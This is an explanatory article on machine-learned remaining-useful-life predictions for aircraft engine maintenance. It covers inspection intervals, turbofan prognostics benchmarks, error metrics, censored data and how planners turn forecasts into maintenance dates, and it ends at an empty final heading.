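# Machine-learned maintenance predictions in aviation: how they reach planners, technicians and pilots

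## Condition-based maintenance and the people in it

Aircraft maintenance is the inspection, repair and replacement work that keeps an aircraft fit to fly. *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* (Rajamani, 2025) cites industry figures showing that airlines spent about $94 billion on maintenance in 2023, roughly 11% of their total expenses, and that engines account for nearly half the cost of maintaining an aircraft. Much of this work follows a schedule of dates, flights or flying hours. Under condition-based maintenance, the measured condition of a part determines when someone works on it. Sensors on the aircraft supply many of the measurements, and software can use them to estimate the part's remaining useful life, roughly how much longer it will last. Some of that software uses machine learning. The estimate has an effect only if people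 act on it, and an analyst, a planner, a technician and several others are involved before the aircraft's next flight.

### Four ways to maintain a bearing

The main bearings of a jet engine support its spinning shafts. Heat and load slowly degrade their surfaces until small flakes of metal break off into the oil that lubricates them. If a bearing keeps shedding metal, it will eventually stop supporting the shaft properly, and the crew may have to shut the engine down.

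An operator could wait for that to happen and then repair the damage. This is corrective maintenance, and it suits equipment whose failure matters little, but it is a poor policy for an engine bearing. *An Analysis of Barriers Preventing the Widespread Adoption of Predictive and Prescriptive Maintenance* (Teubert, Pohya and Gorospe, 2023) gives the coffee machine as an example of equipment it suits.

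Under fixed-interval maintenance, the operator replaces or overhauls the bearing after a set number of hours, whatever its condition. Engineers choose the interval from the spread of ages at which such bearings fail. If they accept a 1% chance of failure, they pick the age by which 1% have failed, and the other 99% come out of the engine with life left.

The trade-off can be worse for a whole engine. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, the United Airlines study behind much of today's practice, Nowlan and Heap (1978) calculated the effect of an age limit on one turbine engine. With no limit, about 552 engines failed and went to the shop per million hours of operation. A compulsory overhaul at 2,000 hours cut the failures to about 416 but also sent in about 302 engines that had not failed. The shop therefore handled 166 more engines to prevent 136 failures. An engine can fail in many ways,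 each with its own typical age, so there is often no single age at which the whole engine wears out. Fixed limits still make sense for simple parts that fatigue predictably, such as turbine disks.

Condition-based maintenance leaves a bearing in place until a measurement shows damage. Traditionally, a magnetic plug in the oil line, called a chip detector, catches metal flakes, and a technician pulls it out to inspect it, every 100 flight hours in Rajamani's example. Nowlan and Heap call such inspections "on-condition" tasks because they are done at fixed intervals but lead to a repair only if they find damage. A newer engine may carry a sensor that continuously monitors debris in the flowing oil, and the manufacturer might then extend the interval between chip-detector checks to 500 hours, a type of change called a maintenance credit.

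Predictive maintenance adds a forecast of when the bearing will reach its limit, based on the bearing's present state, a model of how bearings degrade and an assumption about the flying to come. A planner who knows only that the bearing needs attention now has to react, but one with a forecast may be able to book the work for a night when the hangar and the spare part are both available. Teubert and colleagues treat predictive maintenance as a separate strategy from condition-based maintenance, while *Condition-Based Maintenance in Aviation* (2023), by a group from several universities and the airline KLM, counts forecasting as part of condition-based maintenance.

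Fault detection establishes that something is abnormal, such as a rising debris count. Diagnosis identifies the cause and how bad it is, for example that a bearing is flaking and by how much. Prognosis, the forecasting step, estimates how the damage will grow and when the bearing will fail, with some uncertainty. A technician can check a diagnosis by opening the engine, but a prognosis is much harder to check because replacing the bearing early prevents anyone from finding out when it would have failed.

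### The time between warning and failure

Condition-based and predictive maintenance both depend on detecting damage before the part stops working. Nowlan and Heap define a functional failure as the inability of an item to meet a specified performance standard, and a potential failure as a physical condition that shows a functional failure is imminent. For the bearing, debris above an agreed limit would be the potential failure, and the functional failure comes when the bearing can no longer carry the shaft as it should. The time between the two is the potential-failure interval, or P-F interval. People have to notice the problem, make a decision and do the work within that interval.

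Nowlan and Heap set three conditions for relying on this interval. Inspectors must be able to detect reduced resistance to a specific kind of failure, they must be able to define in advance what counts as a potential failure, and the interval must be reasonably consistent from one unit to the next. Many failures do not meet these conditions, either because engineers do not understand them well enough or because the warning comes too late to be useful.

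The checks also have to come more often than the interval is long, as Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination* puts the rule. Suppose that flaking becomes detectable 60 hours before a bearing fails. An inspection every 100 hours could miss the whole episode. For helicopter vibration monitoring that serves an airworthiness purpose, EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), a text from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives the rule a number:

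PI ≥ 3 × MIDR

PI is the "prognostic interval", the demonstrated safe operating time after damage becomes detectable. MIDR is the longest permitted gap between reviews of the data. The factor of three gives people at least three chances to catch the fault. If the PI is 60 hours, someone must review the data at least every 20 hours. The first review might come 20 hours after the damage became detectable, leaving 40 hours for everything else.

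EASA bases this calculation on the shortest interval that the designer expects. Times to failure vary so much that an average would be a dangerous guide to how long a particular bearing has left. Even when EASA classes a failure's progression as "non-complex", the longest time to failure in comparable tests may be ten times the shortest.

The remaining time also shrinks as the damage grows, so inspectors may need to look more often. Nowlan and Heap reproduce an inspection schedule for the guide vanes inside a Boeing 747 engine. The first inspection came at 600 hours, and the next was due 600, 200, 75 or 30 hours later, depending on how far burning had spread across the metal.

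### From the engine to the ground

Health monitoring turns a physical change in the bearing into information a person can act on. Rajamani divides the process into sensing, acquisition, transmission, analysis and action.

Sensing and acquisition take place on the aircraft. A sensor in the oil line responds to passing metal, and an onboard unit samples and stores the signal. Vibration readings change with the way the aircraft is flying, so EASA recommends collecting them in particular flight conditions. Transmission sends the data to the ground, over a data link during flight or by download after landing.

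An onboard computer may analyse the debris reading by comparing it with a limit, while computers on the ground can analyse it more precisely and draw on workshop records. *Condition-Based Maintenance in Aviation* describes a standard data architecture that divides analysis into smaller steps, from detecting an abnormal state, through health assessment and prognosis, to advising on what to do. Action is also possible on board, for example through a cockpit indication. For a slowly degrading bearing, however, most of the action happens on the ground, where someone orders an inspection or replaces the part.

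This split makes the chain awkward to regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges in its 2022 guidance, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems*, that most ground systems consist of ordinary commercial hardware and software. It still expects their accuracy and integrity to match the rest of the chain, because a decision about the aircraft may depend on what they display.

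If the bearing data stop arriving, the alerts also stop, which can make the bearing look healthy. The FAA therefore expects operators to have a way of notifying staff when part of the data chain is missing, and it notes that a technician may have to do the traditional check by hand instead.

Information also flows back from the workshop. When a workshop takes a removed bearing apart, it finds out whether the damage was really there. Rajamani calls this evidence the most direct way to validate the analysis, and complains that people who set up monitoring systems often overlook the link to the workshop.

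### Who receives the information

The names of the jobs vary between airlines, and one person may hold more than one of them. An alert about the bearing would typically pass through these hands:

- The data analyst receives the processed readings and any automatic alerts, and decides whether they point to a real change in the bearing or to something else, such as a faulty sensor.
- Maintenance control, the airline's duty desk for technical problems, receives the analyst's finding and decides whether the aircraft needs attention before it flies again.
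- The planning engineer receives the finding or the remaining-life estimate and decides when and where the work should happen; in Europe this job belongs with the continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO), which decides what maintenance an aircraft needs and when.
- The technician receives a work order and decides, from what the engine itself shows, whether the bearing is damaged and what the approved instructions require next.
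- The inspector receives the work for checking and decides whether it meets the required standard.
- The releasing signatory receives the record of the completed work and decides whether to sign the release to service, the statement that the maintenance was done properly and the aircraft may fly.
- The pilot receives the released aircraft with its record of defects, usually without the prediction itself, and decides whether to accept it for the flight.

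Two more parties shape the process without being involved day to day. The design approval holder is the company that holds the approval for the design of the aircraft, engine or modification. It receives test results and fleet data, and decides what the monitoring system should detect and at what level it should raise an alert. The regulator receives the evidence for the system and the operator's plan for using it, and decides whether the operator may rely on the system for airworthiness.

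An operator can contract the monitoring out to the manufacturer or another company, but under FAA guidance the operator remains responsible for the programme.

The analyst's place at the head of the list reflects EASA's distinction between alerts and alarms. An *alert* is any indication the system produces when a reading meets the alerting criteria. It becomes an *alarm* only after further processing or investigation shows that maintenance is needed. The UK CAA's text for helicopters, *AMC1 SPA.HOFO.155 Vibration health monitoring (VHM) system*, likewise describes alerts as normally automatic and directs them to maintenance personnel. EASA does not strictly require a cockpit display for such a system.

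Nowlan and Heap described a different order. In their data on a fleet of Boeing 747s over ten months of 1975, 66% of the failure reports made away from the maintenance base came from flight crews. Crews were the only people present while the machine was running, so they often saw a fault first, even when they could not tell what it was. With remote monitoring, an analyst on the ground may know about a flaking bearing while the engine is running, even though the pilots notice nothing. A technician sent to the aircraft may see nothing wrong from the outside either. The FAA warns that an exceeded alert level "may not be evident to maintenance technicians", and suggests that operators may need to change how they document the resulting work.

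### What machine learning adds

In a conventional monitoring system, an engineer sets the limit. For the oil sensor, it might be a number of particles per hour, chosen from tests, physics and judgement. Other engineers can read that limit and argue about it.

A machine-learned model replaces the written limit with a relation fitted to past data. Its developers collect records from many engines, each pairing a history of sensor readings with what later happened to the bearing. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers in a flexible formula until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as it can. The developers can then feed in readings from an engine still in service and get an estimate for its bearing.

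Ward, Jenab and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Techniques for Condition-Based Maintenance*, see machine learning's main advantage as its ability to capture relationships among many variables that are difficult to express in a traditional model. For example, the same debris count might be of little concern in a recently overhauled engine but point to a problem in an old one that is running hot. A fitted model can account for this difference without anyone writing a rule for the combination, if the training records contain enough similar cases.

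That proviso is serious in aviation because maintenance exists to prevent failures, so successful maintenance leaves few failures to learn from. Nowlan and Heap observe that the purpose of a safety-related life limit is to avoid accumulating failure data, and EASA notes that designers of vibration monitoring typically have only limited data from tests and service. Learned models also still require limits. If a model estimates that a bearing has 80 hours left, someone has to decide whether that is few enough to act on.

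"Machine-learned" and "predictive" also describe different things. An engineer can forecast a bearing's condition without machine learning by extending a straight line through its debris counts, and a learned model may only flag that today's reading is unusual.

Many systems in service still use fixed limits. The FAA defines an alert level as a value set when the aircraft or system is certified, though an operator may act earlier. In the FAA's example, an operator removes a brake with 5% of its wear remaining, rather than at the design approval holder's alert level of 2%, because a more worn brake costs more to repair. GPMS, which supplies helicopter monitoring systems, offers operators a template manual built around thresholds for shaft, bearing and gear vibration, which they can adjust in response to findings.

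Learned models are already on the market. Airbus' *Keeping the fleet flying* (2024) describes an alliance, founded in 2019, that develops failure predictions with machine learning. Boeing's *Airplane Health Management* advertises predictive models validated across more than 44 million flights, with alerts sent directly to airlines' maintenance software. Both accounts come from sellers, however, and in 2023 Teubert and colleagues found that airlines still relied mainly on corrective and fixed-interval maintenance, and that much of what companies called predictive was simple trending or mislabelled condition-based maintenance. Jet engines were the notable exception, largely because the manufacturer typically maintains them for a fixed price per flight hour and so saves money by catching a bad bearing early.

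## What a remaining-useful-life estimate says

Suppose a planner learns that an engine bearing has 80 hours of life left. That figure depends on what counts as the end of the bearing's life, and on how the aircraft will fly until then. Kefalas (2023), in *Data-driven predictive maintenance and time-series applications*, a doctoral thesis, gives a formal definition of remaining useful life (RUL). Slightly simplified, it is:

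RUL(t) = inf{s ≥ t : CI(s) ∉ S} − t

Here t is the present time, and CI is a condition index, a number that tracks the state of the part. S is the range the user permits for that index. The expression inf{…} is the earliest time s, from now on, at which the index is outside S, and subtracting t gives the time left.

For the bearing, the index could be the debris count in the oil. If the sensor now counts 40 particles an hour, the count rises by 0.5 with every hour flown and the permitted maximum is 80, the RUL is 80 flight hours. Lowering the maximum to 60 cuts the RUL to 40 flight hours, although the bearing's condition has not changed. Like a functional failure, the end of life need not be a breakdown, as Kefalas notes. The definition puts the end of life at the first crossing of the maximum, so a single noisy reading above it would also count, which is one reason to smooth the readings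 first.

Future use matters just as much. If the aircraft moves to a harsher route and the debris count starts rising by 1 an hour, the estimate falls from 80 hours to 40. Sankararaman and Goebel (2013), in *Why is the Remaining Useful Life Prediction Uncertain?*, call the unknown future the most important source of uncertainty in prognostics. They also list imperfect knowledge of the part's present state, errors in the model of how it wears, and approximations in the calculation that combines them.

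### One number, a distribution and an interval

A point estimate is one number, such as 80 hours. A probability distribution gives the likelihood of every possible remaining life. An interval has a lower and an upper bound and a stated probability, say 90%, that the true value lies between them. Such intervals are calibrated if, over many parts, about 90% of them contain the part's actual remaining life. Checking calibration therefore requires many parts with known failure times, because one bearing's outcome cannot confirm or refute a 90% interval.

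A bearing in service has one definite condition, even if nobody knows exactly what it is. Sankararaman and Goebel therefore argue that a distribution for a single monitored part describes the analyst's knowledge rather than variation among parts. A better sensor can narrow the distribution without changing the bearing.

They also warn against assuming that the distribution is a symmetrical bell curve. In the debris example, the RUL is 80 hours if the count rises by 0.5 an hour, 160 hours if it rises by 0.25, and 53 hours if it rises by 0.75. Equal errors in the rate therefore change the RUL by unequal amounts. For a battery that Sankararaman and Goebel discuss, the distribution near the end, when the estimate mattered, was so lopsided that the most likely end time was almost the earliest possible one. A bell curve would have been badly wrong about the likely end time.

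Two bearings can have the same mean RUL of 80 flying hours and still need maintenance at different times. Suppose bearing A will fail between 70 and 90 hours from now and bearing B between 20 and 140, with every moment in each range equally likely. If the next free hangar slot is 60 hours away, A will last until then, but B has a one-in-three chance of failing first. If the airline accepts a 5% chance of failure, it can run A for 71 hours but B for only 26. A planner who receives only "80 hours" for each bearing can't tell which one needs maintenance sooner.

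The mean RULs of the two bearings also diverge as the bearings run. After 60 hours, A has a mean RUL of 20 hours. B may have failed by then, but if it hasn't, its mean RUL is 40 hours, because the shorter lives have been ruled out. Subtracting the hours flown since last week from last week's estimate therefore gives the right figure for A but one that is too low for B.

### Learning from engines that ran to failure

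To learn RUL directly, a model needs records of parts whose failure times are known. Most published research on aircraft engines uses simulated records. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) used C-MAPSS, a NASA computer model of a turbofan engine, to simulate components losing efficiency and airflow at an exponentially growing rate, starting from a random amount of initial wear. The resulting data sets are also called C-MAPSS. Each row covers one flight, or cycle, and contains three operating settings and 21 sensor readings.

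The simplest of the four sets, FD001, has 100 training engines, one operating condition and one kind of fault. The hardest, FD004, has about 250 training engines and six operating conditions. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2022) lists two kinds of fault in FD004, in the high-pressure compressor and the fan.

Hossain, Seyam and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life*, follow a fairly typical procedure:

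1. They discard seven sensors whose readings barely change, and rescale the other 14 to run from 0 to 1.
2. They label every flight with the number of flights left. If an engine failed on flight 200, flight 150 gets the label 50. They cap the labels at 125, so flight 20 gets 125 and not 180. Early readings from a healthy engine contain little information about exactly how long it will last, and the cap keeps the model from straining to predict it.
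3. They cut each record into overlapping windows of 40 flights, and give each window the label of its last flight. The 200-flight engine yields 161 windows.
4. They train four neural networks to shrink the squared differences between outputs and labels, then train a fifth model to combine the networks' estimates.
5. For the test, they use other engines whose records stop some time before failure. The model takes the last 40 flights of each engine and returns one number, which they compare with the true RUL.

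A newer dataset, N-CMAPSS, simulates airline flying more closely. In *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics*, Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) fed the engine model conditions recorded on a commercial jet and kept readings from the climb, cruise and descent instead of one row per flight. Their condition index is the smallest of four remaining margins. Three measure how far the fan and compressors are from unstable airflow, and the fourth is for exhaust temperature. The engine's life ends when any margin runs out or the engine passes 100 flights.

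In N-CMAPSS, the start of a fault also depends on past use. Each component can absorb a certain amount of energy before abnormal wear begins, so wear begins after fewer flights when the flights are longer. In three example engines, abnormal wear began after 36 short flights, 24 medium flights and 19 long flights, respectively. An RUL counted in flights therefore needs adjusting when an engine moves to a route with longer or shorter flights.

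### Early errors and late errors

Researchers usually summarise a model's accuracy with the root-mean-square error (RMSE). They square each difference between the estimated and true RUL, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (estimated RUL − true RUL)²]

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If a model is wrong by 2, 2, 2 and 14 flights, its average error is 5 flights but its RMSE is 7.2. A model with an RMSE of 10 flights can therefore be wrong by more than 10 flights on some estimates.

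RMSE also gives early and late errors of the same size equal weight. If a model predicts failure 20 flights too early, the airline may replace a part that still has useful life, but if the prediction is 20 flights too late, the part may fail in service. NASA's instructions for a 2008 competition, *Prognostics Data Challenge*, state that "it is better to predict failure too soon than too late".

The usual scoring formula builds in that preference. In the version that *PHM Society Data Challenge 2021* uses, by the group behind N-CMAPSS, an estimate that is wrong by d flights adds this penalty:

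- e^(d/13) − 1 if the estimated RUL is too short;
- e^(d/10) − 1 if the estimated RUL is too long.

The penalty is about 3.7 for a prediction 20 flights too early and 6.4 for one 20 flights too late. At 50 flights, the penalties are about 46 and 147, so a single very late prediction can dominate a model's score. The 2021 challenge averages the penalties and then averages the result with the RMSE. Other studies sum the penalties, so the total grows with the number of predictions. The constants 10 and 13 are the same for every part and airline, so a good score does not show that a model suits the actual costs of either mistake.

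Neither measure tests an interval, so researchers count how often the true RUL falls inside it. Noot, Martin and Birmele (2025), in *LSTM and Transformers based methods for Remaining Useful Life Prediction considering Censored Data*, built intervals for C-MAPSS with a method called conformal prediction. They set aside a tenth of the training data, measured the model's errors on it, and found the margin that covered 95% of those errors. They added that margin to each new estimate and subtracted it to get the interval's two ends. On FD001 the margin was about 28 cycles.

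The intervals should have contained the true RUL 95% of the time, and did so for 91% of engines on FD001, 98% on FD002 and 97% on FD004, but only 60% on FD003. The small number of engines set aside may partly explain the FD003 result, since a tenth of that dataset is only about ten engines and the method's guarantee depends on their resembling the ones to come. Noot and colleagues also point out that wide intervals can achieve good coverage and still be of little use. For example, a margin of 28 cycles around an estimate of 10 covers everything from immediate failure to 38 more flights.

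*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) describes a network that outputs both a mean RUL and a variance, so the width of the interval can vary from engine to engine. The network's 95% intervals contained the true RUL 93.5% to 95.2% of the time across the four C-MAPSS datasets.

### A small model with readable parts

Many accurate RUL models are large neural networks whose internal numbers do not correspond to any particular component. In *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate RUL while keeping a separate, meaningful reading for each part of the engine, so that the model could help show both how much life is left and which component is wearing out.

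Their model needs only 13 numbers from each N-CMAPSS flight. These are the averages of 13 sensors during cruise, corrected for flight conditions and smoothed from flight to flight. The numbers then pass through four levels:

- Small groups of three sensors give estimates of the efficiency and airflow of each of the five main rotating components.
- Fixed thresholds convert those estimates into a damage value for each component, from 0 to 1.
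- The model combines the component values into one damage value for each of the engine's two shafts.
- The two shaft values give the RUL. If any component's estimated damage reaches 1, the RUL is zero.

The calculations consist of 411 if-then rules. For example, if the temperature behind the high-pressure compressor is high, the pressure in the bypass duct is low and the burner pressure is medium, one rule supplies a value for the compressor's efficiency. The rules are "fuzzy" because a temperature can count as partly medium and partly high, and the model blends the rules' results accordingly. The model has 333 adjustable parameters, compared with 10,631 to about 4.1 million in the earlier N-CMAPSS models that Henry and colleagues list.

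The order of training keeps the component readings meaningful. Henry and colleagues first fitted the sensor rules to the true component conditions, which the simulator supplies, and froze those rules. They then fitted the top levels, which hold 63 of the 333 parameters, to RUL. If they had trained everything for RUL at once, the algorithm could have turned a "compressor damage" value into any number that improved the final estimate.

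On the standard test engines, the root-mean-square error was 8.44 cycles for the ten engines with faults in several components and 11.51 cycles for all 39 engines across all fault modes. To measure how much accuracy was lost by keeping the component readings, the researchers let the training for remaining useful life reshape the component damage layer. In cross-validation on multi-fault engines, this reduced the error from 8.07 to 6.78 cycles, so preventing the reshaping had added about 1.3 cycles of error. An engine-by-engine comparison gave a larger difference of 2.14 cycles, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.34. An airline that wants to know where to look as well as when might find either loss of accuracy acceptable.

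A harder test withheld one data set at a time from training, usually a whole fault mode, and the model then predicted RUL for those engines. Most errors were between about 10 and 13 cycles. For engines whose only fault was in the fan, the error rose to 19.59 cycles, and the estimates were too optimistic. That error is only modestly better than the roughly 24 cycles that would have come from always guessing those engines' average RUL, a figure inferred from the share of variation that Henry and colleagues say the model explained.

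The likely cause is that fan wear hardly shows in cruise averages. Henry and colleagues tried all 286 possible groups of three sensors, and none gave a reading specific enough to the fan or the low-pressure compressor. They suggest, but have not tested, that the engine's controller holds fan speed steady in cruise, so fan wear appears as changes in fuel flow and temperature that other faults also cause. As the fan deteriorated, its damage value rose only part of the way, and the RUL stayed too high. An engineer who looked at the damage values might notice them levelling off, but someone who received only the RUL would be reassured about an engine close to failure.

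The model also returns a point estimate without an interval, so the fan engines' estimates have no wider margin than the others. One preparation step takes each engine's normal readings from the first fifth of its life, but in service nobody knows how long that is until the engine has failed. Henry and colleagues disclose this and propose using a fixed number of early flights instead, but they did not measure how the change would affect the error.

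### Comparing recent results

The errors reported for other recent models are both smaller and larger, partly because the tests differ. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) reports the smallest, an average RMSE of 3.46 cycles over nine N-CMAPSS sets.

| Work | Simulated engines | Test conditions | RMSE (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | N-CMAPSS, all fault modes | 13 cruise averages per flight; labels capped at the median RUL when faults began | 11.51 |
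| Henry and colleagues | N-CMAPSS, multi-fault engines | Same | 8.44 |
| Cheng and Miao | N-CMAPSS, average of nine sets | Detailed cruise recordings; labels capped at 28 to 43 cycles; best test result from each run | 3.46 |
| Noot and colleagues | N-CMAPSS, one small set | Complete lives of the training engines | 6.24 |
| Noot and colleagues | C-MAPSS, four sets | Labels capped at 130 cycles | 8.54 to 14.75 |
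| Hossain and colleagues | C-MAPSS, the two sets with one operating condition | Labels capped at 125 cycles | 9.99 and 8.61 |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* | C-MAPSS, four sets | Model also estimates its uncertainty | 16.22 to 19.98 |

The cap alone can change the result considerably. If no label exceeds 38 cycles, a model that always predicts 19 can never be wrong by more than 19. Cheng and Miao varied the cap on one N-CMAPSS set while keeping the engines and the type of model the same. The error was 2.66 cycles with a cap of 46, 2.25 with a cap of 38 and 1.76 with a cap of 34. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their cap lowers their error compared with studies that use no cap.

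Cheng and Miao's figure is also favourable because they recorded the lowest test error each model reached during training, which means they used the test engines' actual remaining lives to decide when to stop. An airline could not do that with engines that had yet to fail. Their models also trained on engines with the same fault modes as the test engines, so their error of 4.72 cycles for isolated fan faults does not show how well the models would predict a fault mode absent from training. They advise against ranking N-CMAPSS results from different procedures together.

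Errors also vary over an engine's life. The uncertainty-aware network had an RMSE of 16 to 20 cycles overall, but 5 to 7 cycles for engines within 30 cycles of failure. An airline that needs only a week's notice may care mostly about the smaller figure, but ordering an engine months ahead depends on earlier, less accurate estimates.

The N-CMAPSS collection that Henry and colleagues used contains 7,473 flights by 99 engines, or about 75 flights per engine. An error of 11.51 flights is about 15% of that average. Airline parts can stay in service for thousands of flights, and the benchmark doesn't show that the error would still be about 11 flights for them.

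### Why the accuracy may not carry over to a fleet

Every engine in these simulations runs until it fails. Airlines usually remove or repair a part before it fails, so failure records are scarce. Arias Chao and colleagues note that manufacturers and operators are also reluctant to share the records they have.

Statisticians call the record of a part removed before failure "censored" because it shows how long the part lasted in service, but not how much longer it would have lasted. Mishandling such records biases the model, as *SurvCF(t)* (2026) warns. For example, if four bearings would fail after 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 hours, their mean life is 1,000 hours. An airline that removes any bearing that reaches 1,000 hours would observe two failures and two removals. Its analysts would calculate a mean life of 600 hours if they discarded the removals, or 800 hours if they treated them as failures.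 Both errors underestimate bearing life, so an airline using a model trained on such labels would send good bearings to the workshop.

Noot and colleagues tested a way to use these records properly. Their model learns to predict whether a part will have failed after 10 cycles, 20 cycles and so on, rather than a single RUL. If a part fails after 75 cycles, the answer is "no" up to 70 and "yes" from 80. If it is removed after 75 cycles, before failing, the answers beyond 70 are unknown and the training ignores them.

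They then cut short the records of some C-MAPSS training engines. On FD001, the error of one such model rose from 11.57 cycles with complete records to 12.51 when 70% of the engines had no recorded failure, and to 15.80 at 90%. On FD003, its error rose from 8.54 to 16.09 cycles at 90%, compared with 22.34 for an ordinary model of the same type. The method therefore recovers a good deal of information, at least with a hundred engines or more, but it did worse than the ordinary model on a small N-CMAPSS set.

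This test was still easier than airline service, because Noot and colleagues ended the records at random. Airline technicians remove parts for a reason, such as an alert level, a bad inspection or a shop visit that was due anyway. If they tend to remove the bearings that are deteriorating fastest, the records of the bearings left in service will be a misleading guide to what would have happened to the removed ones.

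Some data sets use the maintenance event as the end point. MathWorks' *winning a predictive maintenance data challenge with engineering expertise* (2025) describes the 2025 PHM Society challenge, in which teams had data from four engines and predicted the number of flights before shop visits for two components and before a compressor wash. These dates are useful to a planner, but they partly reflect the operator's habits. A model trained on them may learn when an airline usually sends engines to the shop, and its estimates could become wrong if the airline changes its policy, even if the engines wear as before.

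Henry and colleagues note that wear in the N-CMAPSS simulation always ends in failure, so their rule that full damage means zero RUL would need reworking for components that a workshop can restore. They also withheld the engine's age from their model. When every simulated engine fails, age alone is a strong predictor of the time left, so a model could score well without detecting any wear. Age would mislead the model once the data included repairs and early removals.

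More sensor readings do not make up for having too few recorded failures. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, count an engine's whole life as one example, however many readings it contains. Under their general bound, halving the permitted gap between a model's mean squared error in training and on new engines requires about four times as many complete lives. For deep networks, building in the known physics of wear can reduce the number of lives needed by a factor of 10 to 100, but only if the physics is right for that part.

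Real components also vary more than simulated ones. In *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) studied air compressors from commercial aircraft, using records from entry into service to final removal. They report that components of the same design in a real fleet can differ in total life by a factor of three or four. Their best indicator of wear was surge margin, the distance from unstable airflow. Ordinary variations in operation changed it about as much as thousands of flight hours of wear did, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about a compressor's health from a single reading unless they allowed for how the aircraft was flying.

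Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on some compressors did poorly on others from different aircraft or installation positions, mainly because the compressors' lifespans differed. A model trained on compressors that last about 5,000 hours may predict that one at 4,500 hours is near the end of its life, even if it will last 15,000. They corrected for this by estimating each compressor's likely lifespan from its early flights, and report consistent improvements. They withhold the aircraft type and fleet size for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many failures the result is based on.

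## From an estimate to a maintenance date

A planner who receives a forecast that a part has about 100 flights left must still decide which day to replace it. Technicians can do the work only when the aircraft is on the ground for long enough in a place with the right people, tools and spare part, so the planner has only a few maintenance slots to choose from. The best slot depends on the forecast's spread as well as its average, the cost of a failure, and which other aircraft need the hangar.

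### Where the slots come from

Bieber, Lee and Mitici (2020), in *Hazards and Safety Barriers related with CBM technologies*, describe how KLM divides this work. Their report belongs to ReMAP, a four-year European research project on condition-based maintenance that began in June 2018. At KLM, four people or teams turn a problem into a booked job:

- The ground-time planner studies the flight schedule and finds periods when an aircraft can stay in the hangar.
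- A technical specialist in the maintenance control centre turns a crew complaint or a monitoring signal into a work order, after consulting engineers.
- The planning adjuster sends the order to line mechanics if they can do the job outside the hangar, and otherwise passes it on to the hangar planner.
- The hangar planner fits the job into a slot, after checking that staff, equipment, parts and instructions are available.

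Any of these steps can rule out a date. The hangar may be full, the only spare may be away for repair, or the aircraft's route may keep it far from base. The slots also contain fixed-interval work, which planners bundle into large periodic checks. If one of those tasks covers the same part and falls due first, the planner cannot postpone it on the basis of a favourable forecast alone, because changing an approved interval needs permission.

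When Bieber and colleagues wrote their paper, the team that would supply forecasts was not yet fully in place, and nobody had decided which of the staff who create maintenance tasks would use the forecasts. Their diagram of the future process therefore connects the team to those staff with dotted lines.

### Choosing among three slots

Suppose a part's predicted time to failure follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 flights and a standard deviation of 20. About two-thirds of such parts would fail between 80 and 120 flights from now. The aircraft has maintenance slots after 40, 60 and 80 flights. A planned removal costs 1 unit and a failure in service costs 10. These costs are invented, but real failures are expensive. *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (de Pater, 2024) cites industry figures of $10,000 or more for each hour of delay and $100,000 or more for a cancelled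 flight.

If p is the chance that the part fails before the slot, the expected cost is:

1 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 1 + 9p

The planner divides that cost by the average number of flights such a part would complete before removal or failure. This average is slightly lower than the number of flights a part would complete if it lasted until the slot, because some parts fail before then.

| Slot | Chance of earlier failure (standard deviation 20) | Cost per flight | Chance of earlier failure (standard deviation 10) | Cost per flight |
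|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 flights | 0.1% | 0.025 | almost 0 | 0.025 |
| 60 flights | 2.3% | 0.020 | 0.003% | 0.017 |
| 80 flights | 15.9% | 0.031 | 2.3% | 0.015 |

If the mean stays at 100 flights, changing the stated uncertainty alone can change the best maintenance date. With a standard deviation of 20 flights, the slot at 60 flights is the cheapest. With a standard deviation of 10, waiting until 80 is no riskier than waiting until 60 was in the first case, and 80 becomes the best slot. With a standard deviation of 30, the best slot would be 40, though only narrowly.

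A model that understates its uncertainty can therefore be expensive. If it gives a standard deviation of 10 flights when the true figure is 20, the planner will choose the slot at 80 flights, expecting a 2.3% chance of failure when the actual chance is 15.9%. The cost per flight will be about 50% higher than if the planner had chosen the slot at 60.

With the original standard deviation of 20, the slot at 80 flights becomes the best choice if a failure costs less than about 3.4 times as much as a planned removal. Hangar space can matter just as much. If another aircraft has already taken the slot at 60, the planner should choose 40 over 80, which gives up 20 flights compared with 60. If the spare also won't arrive until flight 50, only the slot at 80 remains. The planner could then justify paying up to about 0.65 units, roughly two-thirds of the cost of a planned removal, to get the slot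 at 60 back.

This calculation counts only the flights still to come, so the figures in the table overstate the value of a few more flights for a part that has already flown many. The figures would be right for a newly installed part whose successors all had the same forecast. Koutas and Straub (2026), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, criticise studies that calculate a cost rate from one monitored part's own forecast. They argue that an airline should minimise its long-run cost across all the parts that will occupy the same position in turn.

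Suppose such parts typically last 200 flights and cost the airline 1.2 units each, including failures, or 0.006 units per flight. Waiting for the slot at 60 instead of taking the one at 40 postpones the next part by about 20 flights, which saves 0.12 units, but it adds 0.19 units to the expected cost of failure. The planner should now take the slot at 40. By the same reasoning, the planner should wait for the slot at 60 if the standard deviation is 10, so the narrower forecast still moves the date 20 flights later.

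### Forty engines and one hangar

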